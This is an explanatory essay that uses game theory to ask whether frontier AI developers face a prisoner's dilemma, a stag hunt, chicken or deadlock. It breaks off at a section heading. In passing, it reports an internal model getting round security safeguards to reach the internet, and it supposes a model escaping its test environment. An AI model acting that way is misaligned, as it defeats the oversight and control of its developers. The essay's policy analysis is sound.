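# Which game are frontier AI developers playing? Telling prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken apart from evidence

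## Three games and the preferences that separate them

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some of their leaders say publicly that the technology is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and that a company that slows down loses ground to its competitors. People who debate this often use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and describe the developers as playing a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken. The players' preferences differ from game to game, and so do the prospects for mutual restraint.

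If one developer stopped, would the others slow down too, try to pull ahead, or carry on as they would have anyway? On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Pre-training is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. This does little to show which game they are playing, because in all three a developer that slows down alone does worse than the rival that keeps going.

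### Two developers and four outcomes

The simplest model has two developers, A and B. Each can race, meaning develop as fast as possible, or restrain, meaning slow down for the sake of safety. That makes four outcomes, and game theorists have a letter for what each is worth to a player:

- T, for "temptation": racing while the rival restrains
- R, for "reward": both restrain
- P, for "punishment": both race
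- S, for "sucker": restraining while the rival races

The ranking of these four payoffs, called the payoff order, determines which game the two developers are playing. The numbers in the tables below show only this ranking.

A payoff covers everything a developer cares about, money included but not money alone. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is an argument for ranking S below P, and it does not rest on profit. (It is also a convenient argument for a company that sells AI models, which does not make it false.)

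### The payoff tables

In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

Prisoner's dilemma: T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker told to psychologists. Two prisoners are held separately, and a prosecutor offers each leniency for confessing. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

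When the prisoners are replaced by developers A and B, each column of the table shows A's payoffs for one choice by B. If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is better for A whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

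Mutual racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium (an outcome from which neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone). A developer that switched from mutual racing to restraint would drop from 2 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side could move from 3 to 4 by racing. Nor are the two outcomes in which only one side races, because the other side could move from 0 to 2 by racing too. The argument is hard to escape because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), it requires only that each player know its own payoffs. A developer with these preferences races even if it is certain that its rival will choose restraint.

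Stag hunt: R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can bring down a stag only by working together, but either can leave the other and catch a hare alone. The preferences differ from those in the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of the two best outcomes. A developer in a stag hunt would rather have both developers hold back than be the only one racing ahead, perhaps because it thinks that even a lone racer runs a serious risk of disaster.

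That swap removes the dominant strategy. If B restrains, A prefers to restrain (4 against 3), and if B races, A prefers to race (2 against 0). A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the developers can get stuck in mutual racing even though both prefer mutual restraint. A cautious developer may race simply because racing guarantees it at least 2, while restraint can leave it with 0.

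Chicken: T = 4, R = 3, S = 2, P = 0

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. The game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of the two worst outcomes, because mutual racing, which corresponds to the crash, is now worse than restraining alone. A prefers to race if B restrains (4 against 3) but to restrain if B races (2 against 0). The equilibria are therefore the two outcomes in which one developer races and the other restrains. Mutual restraint is unstable, as in the dilemma, because each developer would rather race while the other restrains.

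(The stag hunt and chicken each have a further equilibrium in which both sides choose at random, restraining two times in three on these numbers. Companies do not usually draw lots over their training schedules, so little in the argument about AI turns on it.)

### Three questions that sort the games

To place a developer, one needs its answers to three questions:

1. If the rival restrains, does it prefer to restrain? (R against T)
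2. If the rival races, does it prefer to race? (P against S)
3. Does it prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing? (R against P)

A developer that would do whatever its rival does is in a stag hunt, and one that would do the opposite is in chicken. If it would race whatever its rival does, racing is dominant, and the game may be a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. In deadlock, the developer prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. For example, if T = 4, P = 3, R = 2 and S = 0, two developers race and get 3 each, and an agreement to slow down would leave each with 2. The prisoner's dilemma and deadlock look alike from outside because everybody races in both, and they differ only in whether R is greater than P.

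The last case is a developer that would restrain whatever its rival did. Game theorists call this game harmony, and its only equilibrium is mutual restraint. Definitions vary slightly. The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, uses the word only for players who would rather restrain alone than race alone, which puts S above T. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) also includes the order R > T > S > P, in which restraint is still dominant because R is greater than T and S is greater than P.

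| Game | Payoff order | If the rival restrains | If the rival races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | race | race | both race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | race | race | both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | restrain | race | both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | race | restrain | one races, the other restrains |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | restrain | restrain | both restrain |

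Comparing R with P is needed only to tell the dilemma from deadlock, if a rival's restraint never leaves a developer worse off (T is at least P, and R is at least S). In a stag hunt, for example, R is above T and T is at least P, so R must be above P. That assumption about restraint seems safe enough for companies that compete for the same customers and would suffer in the same disaster.

The definition of restraint matters more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Anyone who believes that has a good reason to rank R above P. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build it first. Someone who holds both views could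 prefer a mutual slowdown to mutual racing, but mutual racing to a full halt. So the same two companies might be in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt over a slowdown and in deadlock over a full halt.

### What restraint would take in each game

In a prisoner's dilemma, promises and good information are not enough, because each developer would break an agreement even if it fully expected the other to keep it. The payoffs have to change. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, treats the games as neighbours, where a change in the ranking of payoffs can turn one into another, and gives enforceable sanctions as one way to change the ranking. Suppose a regulator fines any developer that races, and the fine is worth 1.5 on the payoff scale in the tables above. T falls from 4 to 2.5 and P from 2 to 0.5, while R stays at 3 and S at 0. R is now above T, so the game has become a stag hunt. With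 a fine above 2, P also falls below S, and restraint becomes dominant. With a fine below 1, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

Players who meet repeatedly can enforce restraint without a government, because each can punish racing in one round by refusing to hold back in the next. Oye lists the prospect of future rounds, the payoffs and the number of players among the factors that explain why states sometimes cooperate with no authority above them. But Oye adds that one round must not change the payoffs of the next. A developer that expected a single lead to settle the contest for good would have little to fear from retaliation.

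In a stag hunt, neither developer wants to cheat on a deal that the other is keeping, so in principle the deal needs no penalties. But each developer needs to be confident that the other has slowed down. Inspectors and shared records might be enough to sustain the deal, whereas a prisoner's dilemma would also require fines.

Chicken rewards whoever commits to racing first. If A can convince B that it will not slow down, B gets 2 by slowing down and 0 by racing, so B slows down and A gets 4. Each side therefore has a motive to convince the other that it won't slow down, and if both commit to racing, they end up with the outcome each likes least. Repeated play helps in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but it may make matters worse in chicken. As Oye points out, a driver may refuse to swerve today to build a reputation that makes others swerve tomorrow.

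In deadlock, the players have nothing to agree on. Oye repeats a warning from fellow political scientist Harrison Wagner that the three games are often the wrong models of international affairs, and that an observer who sees conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties failed to reach a common interest. The warning also applies to AI companies, because the fact that they are racing doesn't prove that they would prefer not to.

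### When one developer moves first

The tables treat the two choices as simultaneous, but a developer that announces a pause has moved first, and its rival can see the pause before choosing. In a prisoner's dilemma this does not help, because the rival races whether or not the developer pauses, and a developer that foresees this does not pause. David Hume described the same problem with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would benefit from the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return it, so both lose their harvests.

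In a stag hunt, moving in turn nearly removes the problem. The second developer can see the first pause and prefers to match it, so the first can pause without fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this version of the game as presenting few issues of interest, because rational players should have no trouble reaching the good outcome. This assumes that the second player can see what the first has done and that the first knows the second's preferences. Both conditions are hard to meet when companies train their models in private.

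In chicken, if one developer pauses, its rival races. The rival would have given way had the first developer kept going, so the pause changes its behaviour. How the others would respond to one developer stopping therefore depends on the game. In a stag hunt they would slow down too, in chicken they would race, and in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock they would race whether or not it stopped.

Real developers may not rank the outcomes in the same order. Suppose A has the dilemma's payoffs and B has chicken's. A races whatever B does. B knows this, so it restrains and gets 2 instead of racing and getting 0. Bruns calls this combination "Called Bluff". Its only equilibrium is very unequal, because the developer that fears an all-out race more gives way.

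There are also more than two frontier developers. The philosopher Luc Bovens has suggested extending the games to larger groups by asking how a player's better choice changes with the number of others who show restraint. In a many-player chicken, restraint is the better choice when few others show it, and racing is better when most do. In a many-player stag hunt, restraint is better only once enough others have joined in. One company's pause might then not be enough to bring in the rest, even if every company would gladly slow down together.

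## Competing accounts of the game AI developers are in

In most published models of an AI race, the players are countries, usually the United States and China. Companies appear mainly in illustrative quotations from their leaders. Countries and companies do not fear the same losses, so an argument that two governments are in a stag hunt does not show that OpenAI and Anthropic are in one. But each account rests on a premise about payoffs, and one can ask whether it also holds for companies.

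### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

The usual argument is that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks) gains so much that nobody will hold back, even if everyone would be better off doing so. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled this argument for RAND, an American research organisation, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI and receive A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents disasters such as war between great powers, misuse or loss of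 control.

The table shows what one country can expect. The values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4 are only for illustration.

| What happens | Expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Neither accelerates (R) | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate (P) | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |

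In this example, accelerating against a slower rival adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 2 to a country's expected winnings. When the cost c is 1, the gain exceeds it, so T exceeds R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, R exceeds T and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The paper's title therefore describes only the case where countries think the prize outweighs the added danger.

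The set-up also rules out the other two games, chicken and deadlock, in advance. P always exceeds S, so a country always races if the other does, which rules out chicken. Deadlock is impossible because R always exceeds P by exactly c.

In a second version, the countries choose again each round and earn interim returns until AGI arrives, which could happen in any round and ends the game. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the baseline pace brings high returns in the meantime. A company's interim returns are largely its revenue, so if faster releases bring in more customers, it has a reason to race.

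*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models competition between the United States and China, starting with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Defection here means sabotage as well as faster development, so the result does not apply directly to two companies deciding when to train a model.

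Company leaders often describe their position in similar terms. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, says that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He also blames them for those incentives, arguing that they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. These accounts don't establish a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer in a stag hunt would also do worse by slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer must also gain more by racing while others slow down (T) than by slowing down with them (R).

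### The case for a stag hunt

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) grant, as those who want to race believe, that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They also grant that governments understand this and put survival first. They argue that these premises make racing a very bad choice, for three reasons. A rival that expects permanent defeat may attack the project before it is finished. A system that could overwhelm every army would be ruinous if its makers lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to control it. Even a successful project would give a few people in the winning country more power than a democracy could check.

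They conclude that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, though the numbers in their table match their text only if the column player's payoff comes first. If a country thinks its rival will restrain with probability q, it expects 10q from restraining and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. It should therefore restrain whenever q is above 1/9, which is its belief threshold. With the stag hunt payoffs given earlier (4, 3, 2 and 0), the threshold is 2/3.

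Katzke and Futerman infer that a treaty could hold with far from perfect verification and would hardly need enforcement. These conclusions depend heavily on the gap between the values 10 and 2, which they chose for illustration. They also show how a cautious government could end up racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers a Chinese success as bad as a loss of control, it will build one.

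Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar argument, mainly about states. They begin with the payoffs they think advocates of racing assume, a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. They lower P to 1 to account for the added danger of a race. They then lower T to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, since rivals could steal its model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage its data centres. They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy under these payoffs.

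That is true only in the strict sense. With T equal to R, a player facing a restrained rival gets 3 either way, but against a racing rival it gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A player that sees any chance of its rival racing would therefore still race. The game is a stag hunt only if T is less than R. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do say that only the order of their numbers matters, and that extinction may be far worse than an adversary's victory, which would strengthen the case against racing. They take no position on whether to race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. They think restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race.

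*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to pause or race. Pausing removes the risk of catastrophe from a state's own project, while racing carries a 15% risk if that state wins. The cost of losing control, C, is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The model gives each state two thresholds for C. Above the first, the state pauses if its rival pauses. Above the second, it pauses even if its rival races.

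When the states are level, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model), the formulas give two thresholds for the ratio of the harm from losing control to the benefit of winning, about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if the ratio is below 1.6, they are in a stag hunt if it is between the thresholds, and each pauses whatever the other does if it is above 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is less sure it will win by racing has less reason to take the risk.

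Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is currently limited but growing, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that people now take the risk more seriously. They were answering critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, which had objected to a ban by pointing out that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today as a separate question. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), also writing about governments, say in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn that American efforts to win such a race could provoke it.

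### Chicken and the "suicide region"

The game is chicken only if mutual racing is the worst outcome for each developer, worse than letting the rival win. The physicist Arthur Compton expressed that preference when discussing the fear that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman quote the remark as an extreme position that their own argument does not depend on.

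In writing on AI, the premise appears mostly as a side point in papers that favour another game. The RAND model excludes it by assuming that one accelerating country already brings the full cost c, so a country gains no safety by holding back alone. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. If, with the same illustrative numbers as before, one accelerating country brings a cost of 1 and two bring a cost of 4, P falls to 2 while S stays at 3, and the dilemma becomes chicken.

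That assumption is plausible for companies. A developer racing alone might give up part of its lead for safety, whereas two that are nearly tied might give up nothing. According to Roussel and colleagues, too, the temptation to cut corners is greatest when competitors are nearly tied. If a second racer makes disaster much more likely, the company that fears disaster most has a reason to drop out.

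*Elements of Game Theory* (2015) points out that refusing to play chicken against an insistent opponent amounts to swerving. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) describes computer programs that learn chicken by playing each other. When neither anticipates how the other learns, one ends up always giving way, and small differences in their starting settings determine which. A program that anticipates how its opponent learns can do better by moving towards never giving way, which leaves the opponent to yield or take the worst payoff.

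Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a preemption game, a contest over who moves first. In its "suicide region", two players rush to deploy AGI although each expects to lose by doing so. This sounds like chicken, but Tan's conclusion is nearly the opposite of chicken's. The model's players are "sovereign agents", although Tan cites company leaders as examples.

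In a simple example, AGI is worth 6, deploying it reduces the developer's payoff by 1, and there is an even chance that it works safely. If it fails, both players lose 10. The first to deploy expects 3 − 5 − 1 = −3, and the other expects −5 if it gets no share of the prize. Going first is better by 2, even though both payoffs are negative. If each player would lose 100 instead of 10, the expected payoffs are −48 and −50, and going first is still better by 2. Both players face the same expected loss from a disaster, so making the disaster worse doesn't deter either of them from deploying first.

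Tan's race differs from chicken because the player who waits suffers the same disaster as the one who deploys and also gives up the prize, whereas a driver who swerves avoids the crash. An article for the Lowy Institute argues that states treat a guaranteed loss of sovereignty as worse than the risk of catastrophe. This makes the payoff for holding back alone (S) lower than the payoff when both sides race (P), which is the reverse of the order chicken requires.

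Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will deploy if given the chance. These assumptions exclude mutual restraint, so we cannot infer from the argument how R compares with T or P. If a rival races, players in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and deadlock all race too.

Tan's extension to unequal safety standards may fit companies better. If a player thinks its own AGI is likelier to be safe than its rival's, it has an extra reason to go first, equal to the cost of disaster multiplied by the difference in the two chances of success. With a disaster costing 10 and chances of 60% and 50%, the extra is 1. The worse the disaster, the stronger this reason becomes. It resembles Anthropic's argument that a careful developer should not leave the frontier to careless ones. (Two developers can both believe that they are the safer one, but they cannot both be right.)

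### The case for deadlock

People who think that fast progress is good for everyone, or that the danger is small, need not see any dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the arguments for this view, which they oppose. Advanced AI could cure diseases and speed up growth. Safety research may also depend on advanced models, both to study and to use as researchers, so slowing development could slow safety work too. Together, these arguments can place the payoff from mutual racing (P) above the payoff from mutual restraint (R), because a mutual slowdown would delay the benefits and add little safety.

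In the RAND model, this would make the shared cost c negative. If c is −1, the illustrative payoffs become T = 9, P = 7, R = 6 and S = 5, which is the payoff order that defines deadlock.

Someone who is eager to win an AI race could still prefer a slowdown that held everybody back equally. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". People who talk like this put a high value on T and a low one on S, which is consistent with preferring a shared slowdown to a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table for the advocates of racing is a prisoner's dilemma.

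Whether a race is a deadlock can also depend on how far ahead its players look. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game whose payoffs in each round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. In any single round, both players do better if both choose the unsafe option than if both choose the safe one. But unsafe choices raise a player's own risk of disaster by the end of the game. Once the maximum risk passes about 13%, two safe players can expect more in total than two unsafe ones, although the unsafe choice still has the higher payoff in every round. The same technology could therefore put a company that judges its decisions quarter by quarter in a deadlock and a more patient company in a prisoner's dilemma.

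### From countries to companies

A company that loses the race may lose its customers, its investors and perhaps its independence, but it has no sovereignty to lose, and its engineers can find work with the winner. The fear of losing that drives Tan's players, and that *The Manhattan Trap* takes as given, is therefore weaker for a company unless its leaders also believe, as some may, that the winner will control everyone's future. The size of the prize thus depends on what a few executives believe, which cannot be inferred from military strategy.

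A disaster would hit both companies and governments, but a company would bear less of the total harm because most of the people harmed would be neither its shareholders nor its staff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the harm a developer imposes on others from the contest with its rivals and from the lower weight it gives to the future. A company that ignores most of the harm has less reason than a government to rank R above P, so it may be in deadlock where its government would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

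The American government can inspect and fine all American developers, but no authority has such power over the United States and China. A prisoner's dilemma between American developers is therefore easier to escape than the same dilemma between states. This helps less if the developers are also worried about Chinese competitors, whom an American regulator cannot reach. The RAND model leaves out this overlap between company and state competition by assuming that governments guide what their companies do.

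Verification may be harder, however. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspecting superintelligence projects because they expect these projects to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They think controls on AI in general would probably fail, because civilian and military systems are too alike and too widely used. But a commercial developer's frontier model is a general-purpose product, and inspectors looking for the next step towards superintelligence would see the developer's trade secrets.

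A few models have companies as players. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms and find that low risk sustains endless racing while high risk rules it out. Watching real firms race does not show whether they see the risk as high, because, as Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues, people can race even when racing is not their best selfish move.

### What each account predicts

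The table below gives predictions for one developer under each of the four payoff orders. They assume the developer takes a rival's launch to mean the rival is still racing, believes a rival's announced pause is real, and expects the enforced pause and the binding rule to hold every important competitor to the same terms. Tan's preemption game has no column because it does not rank mutual restraint.

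The two rows about pauses by agreement differ in whether the pause is enforced. A developer that ranks T first would like its rivals to stop while it carries on, so it may well sign an unenforced pause without meaning to keep it. This applies even in deadlock, where the developer doesn't want a mutual slowdown. An enforced pause removes the chance to cheat, so each developer must compare R with what it would get without the pause. In a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, that is mutual racing. In chicken, it depends on who the developer thinks will yield. A developer that expects its rivals to yield gives up T by signing, while one that expects to yield itself, or fears that nobody will, gains from signing.

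The prisoner's dilemma and deadlock lead to different predictions only in the last two rows, which cover enforced limits. The stag hunt differs from the other games in the predicted response to a rival's pause, and chicken differs in the response to a rival's launch. A dagger (†) marks cells in the same row that contain the same prediction.

| Event | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Deadlock |
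|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival launches a model | Keeps racing † | Keeps racing † | Slows down if convinced that the rival will not | Keeps racing † |
| A rival pauses | Keeps racing † | Pauses too | Keeps racing † | Keeps racing † |
| Others offer an unenforced mutual pause | Refuses, or signs and breaks it † | Signs and keeps it, if confident that the others will | Refuses, or signs and breaks it † | Refuses, or signs and breaks it † |
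| Others offer an enforced mutual pause | Accepts † | Accepts † | Accepts unless it expects the rival to yield | Refuses |
| Lawmakers propose a binding rule for all | Supports it † | Supports it † | Supports it unless it expects the rival to yield | Opposes it |

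## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about payoffs

The predictions in the table above assume that an observer knows what each developer believes about its rivals. Outsiders rarely know this, and a developer's choices depend on those beliefs as well as on its preferences. A developer that keeps training at full speed may want to race regardless of what its rivals do. It may want to slow down alongside them but doubt that they will. Or it may be unable to afford to slow down, perhaps because it still owes payments on computers it has rented.

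Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what someone chose rather than what they said. The inference is easiest when the choice determines the outcome. A shopper who picks an apple over an orange gets the apple, but a developer that races gets T or P, depending on its rival. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion because it is unclear, and that the problem is especially apparent when they try to apply it to games. Even if we keep the notion, a single act fits several games when we don't know the beliefs behind it.

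### The belief threshold

Let q be the probability that developer A gives to its rival restraining. If A restrains, it expects qR + (1 − q)S. If it races, it expects qT + (1 − q)P. Subtracting one from the other gives

advantage of restraint = q(R − T) − (1 − q)(P − S)

In a stag hunt both brackets are positive. R − T is what A gains by joining a rival that restrains, and P − S is what it loses by holding back alone. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

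q ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

The right-hand side is the belief threshold, which is 2/3 for the stag hunt payoffs used earlier. A developer that puts q at 60% expects a payoff of 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma also races, so their records will be identical as long as the first developer's q stays at 60%.

The threshold depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If holding back alone would destroy the company, S might be −4 instead of 0, which raises the threshold to 6/7. A developer with those payoffs would race even if it were 85% sure that its rival would hold back, and could still truthfully say that it likes mutual restraint best.

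How soon the rival would notice a pause also matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that each want to stop if the other does, but suspect the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops. In one illustrative example, news of a stop takes two units of time on average to arrive. If a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, racing forever is the only equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, stopping together at once is also an equilibrium. Above 17%, a rational firm does better to stop first, expecting a rational rival to stop when the news arrives. These thresholds are low because a joint stop in this example is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race.

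Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make firms less willing to stop. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%. If news takes three units of time to arrive, the firms can still stop together. If it takes one unit, that arrangement fails, because each firm would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile. So an observer could see restraint disappear and return as monitoring improved, even though neither firm's preferences had changed.

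### What happens when beliefs change

A change in q can distinguish games that look alike when q is fixed. The table shows the advantage of restraint when q is 60% and 80%, using the earlier payoffs.

| Game | q = 60% | q = 80% | What the developer does as q rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | −0.2 | +0.4 | switches from racing to restraint |
| Chicken | +0.2 | −0.4 | switches from restraint to racing |
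| Prisoner's dilemma | −1.4 | −1.2 | races throughout |
| Deadlock | −2.4 | −2.2 | races throughout |

In chicken, the advantage of restraint on these payoffs is 2 − 3q, so restraint is better when q is below 2/3 and racing is better when q is above it. The threshold is the same as in the stag hunt, but the direction is reversed. A developer that slows down because it has become more confident of its rival's restraint is behaving as in a stag hunt, and one that speeds up for that reason is behaving as in chicken. We learn less if it carries on as before, because racing may be its dominant strategy, or q may have moved without crossing the threshold, say from 40% to 60%.

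The test cannot distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from deadlock, however often one repeats it. Suppose the dilemma's payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Subtracting 1.5 from both of A's payoffs when B restrains lowers T to 2.5 and R to 1.5, which puts R below P and turns the game into deadlock. But racing still beats restraint by 1 if B restrains and by 2 if B races, so A makes the same choice at every q. The two games differ only in how a developer responds to enforced limits on everyone.

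The test also needs a change in beliefs that did not come from a change in payoffs. Suppose an AI model escapes from its test environment at one company. The company slows down, and a week later so does its rival. The rival may have slowed because it now expects restraint, as in a stag hunt. Or the escape may have frightened it so much that it would have slowed down anyway. (The training pauses of 2026 may likewise have changed developers' expectations and their fears at the same time.)

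Economists get round this by looking for something that affects only one player's payoffs. De Paula and Tang (2011), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games with Incomplete Information*, use this to test whether one player's action makes the same action more or less attractive to another. If a factor that matters only to the rival changes the rival's behaviour, and the player's behaviour changes too, the player must be responding to the rival. They also show that the test can work without such a factor if the players sometimes settle on one equilibrium and sometimes on another. They applied their methods to American radio stations and found, in line with earlier work, that stations have more reason to air commercials at the same time during rush hour and in smaller markets.

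For AI developers, the nearest equivalent would be a court order or a power shortage that held back one company for reasons unrelated to danger. Its rivals would then expect restraint from it without having learned anything new about the risks. The direction of their response would still not be enough to identify the game. De Paula and Tang's test would measure the sign of (R − T) + (P − S), which is positive in both the stag hunt above (3) and the prisoner's dilemma (1), and negative in chicken (−3). In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival's restraint reduces the advantage of racing but never eliminates it. To tell it from a stag hunt, an observer would have to see a developer switch from racing to restraint, and know that nothing else had caused the switch.

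### When the future enforces restraint

Repeated play can make a prisoner's dilemma look like a stag hunt on this test. Suppose two developers play the dilemma every quarter, and each values the next quarter's payoff at d times the current one's. Both follow a grim trigger strategy, restraining until the other races and then racing forever. A developer that keeps restraining gets 3 every quarter, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. One that races gets 4 once and 2 in every later quarter, worth 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when d is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here.

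If d is 0.75, the totals for the whole contest are as follows:

| | The rival uses the grim trigger | The rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uses the grim trigger | 12 | 6 |
| The developer always races | 10 | 8 |

These totals have the payoff order of a stag hunt, although each quarter on its own is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer would start to restrain itself once it believed its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same, because restraint would then give it the higher expected total.

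A developer with stag hunt payoffs does not want to race while its rival restrains, even when it cannot be punished because it is acting in secret or in the last round. One that restrains only for fear of retaliation would race in both cases. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which each firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model. If the agreed pace is half of full speed, a firm that cheats unseen for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work. In this version, restraint at moderate levels of risk lasts only if the period in which cheating can stay hidden is short enough. At high levels of risk, it lasts however long that period is, because neither firm wants to race ahead of a restrained rival even unobserved. Restraint that lasted while companies became more secretive would therefore be better evidence of a stag hunt than restraint under close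 observation.

The period over which one adds up payoffs can matter just as much. Each round in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is a deadlock, but mutual caution can still be worthwhile over the whole game. To identify the game, an observer who knew the payoffs of every round would therefore also need to know the risk of disaster and how far ahead the players look.

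### Degrees of speed

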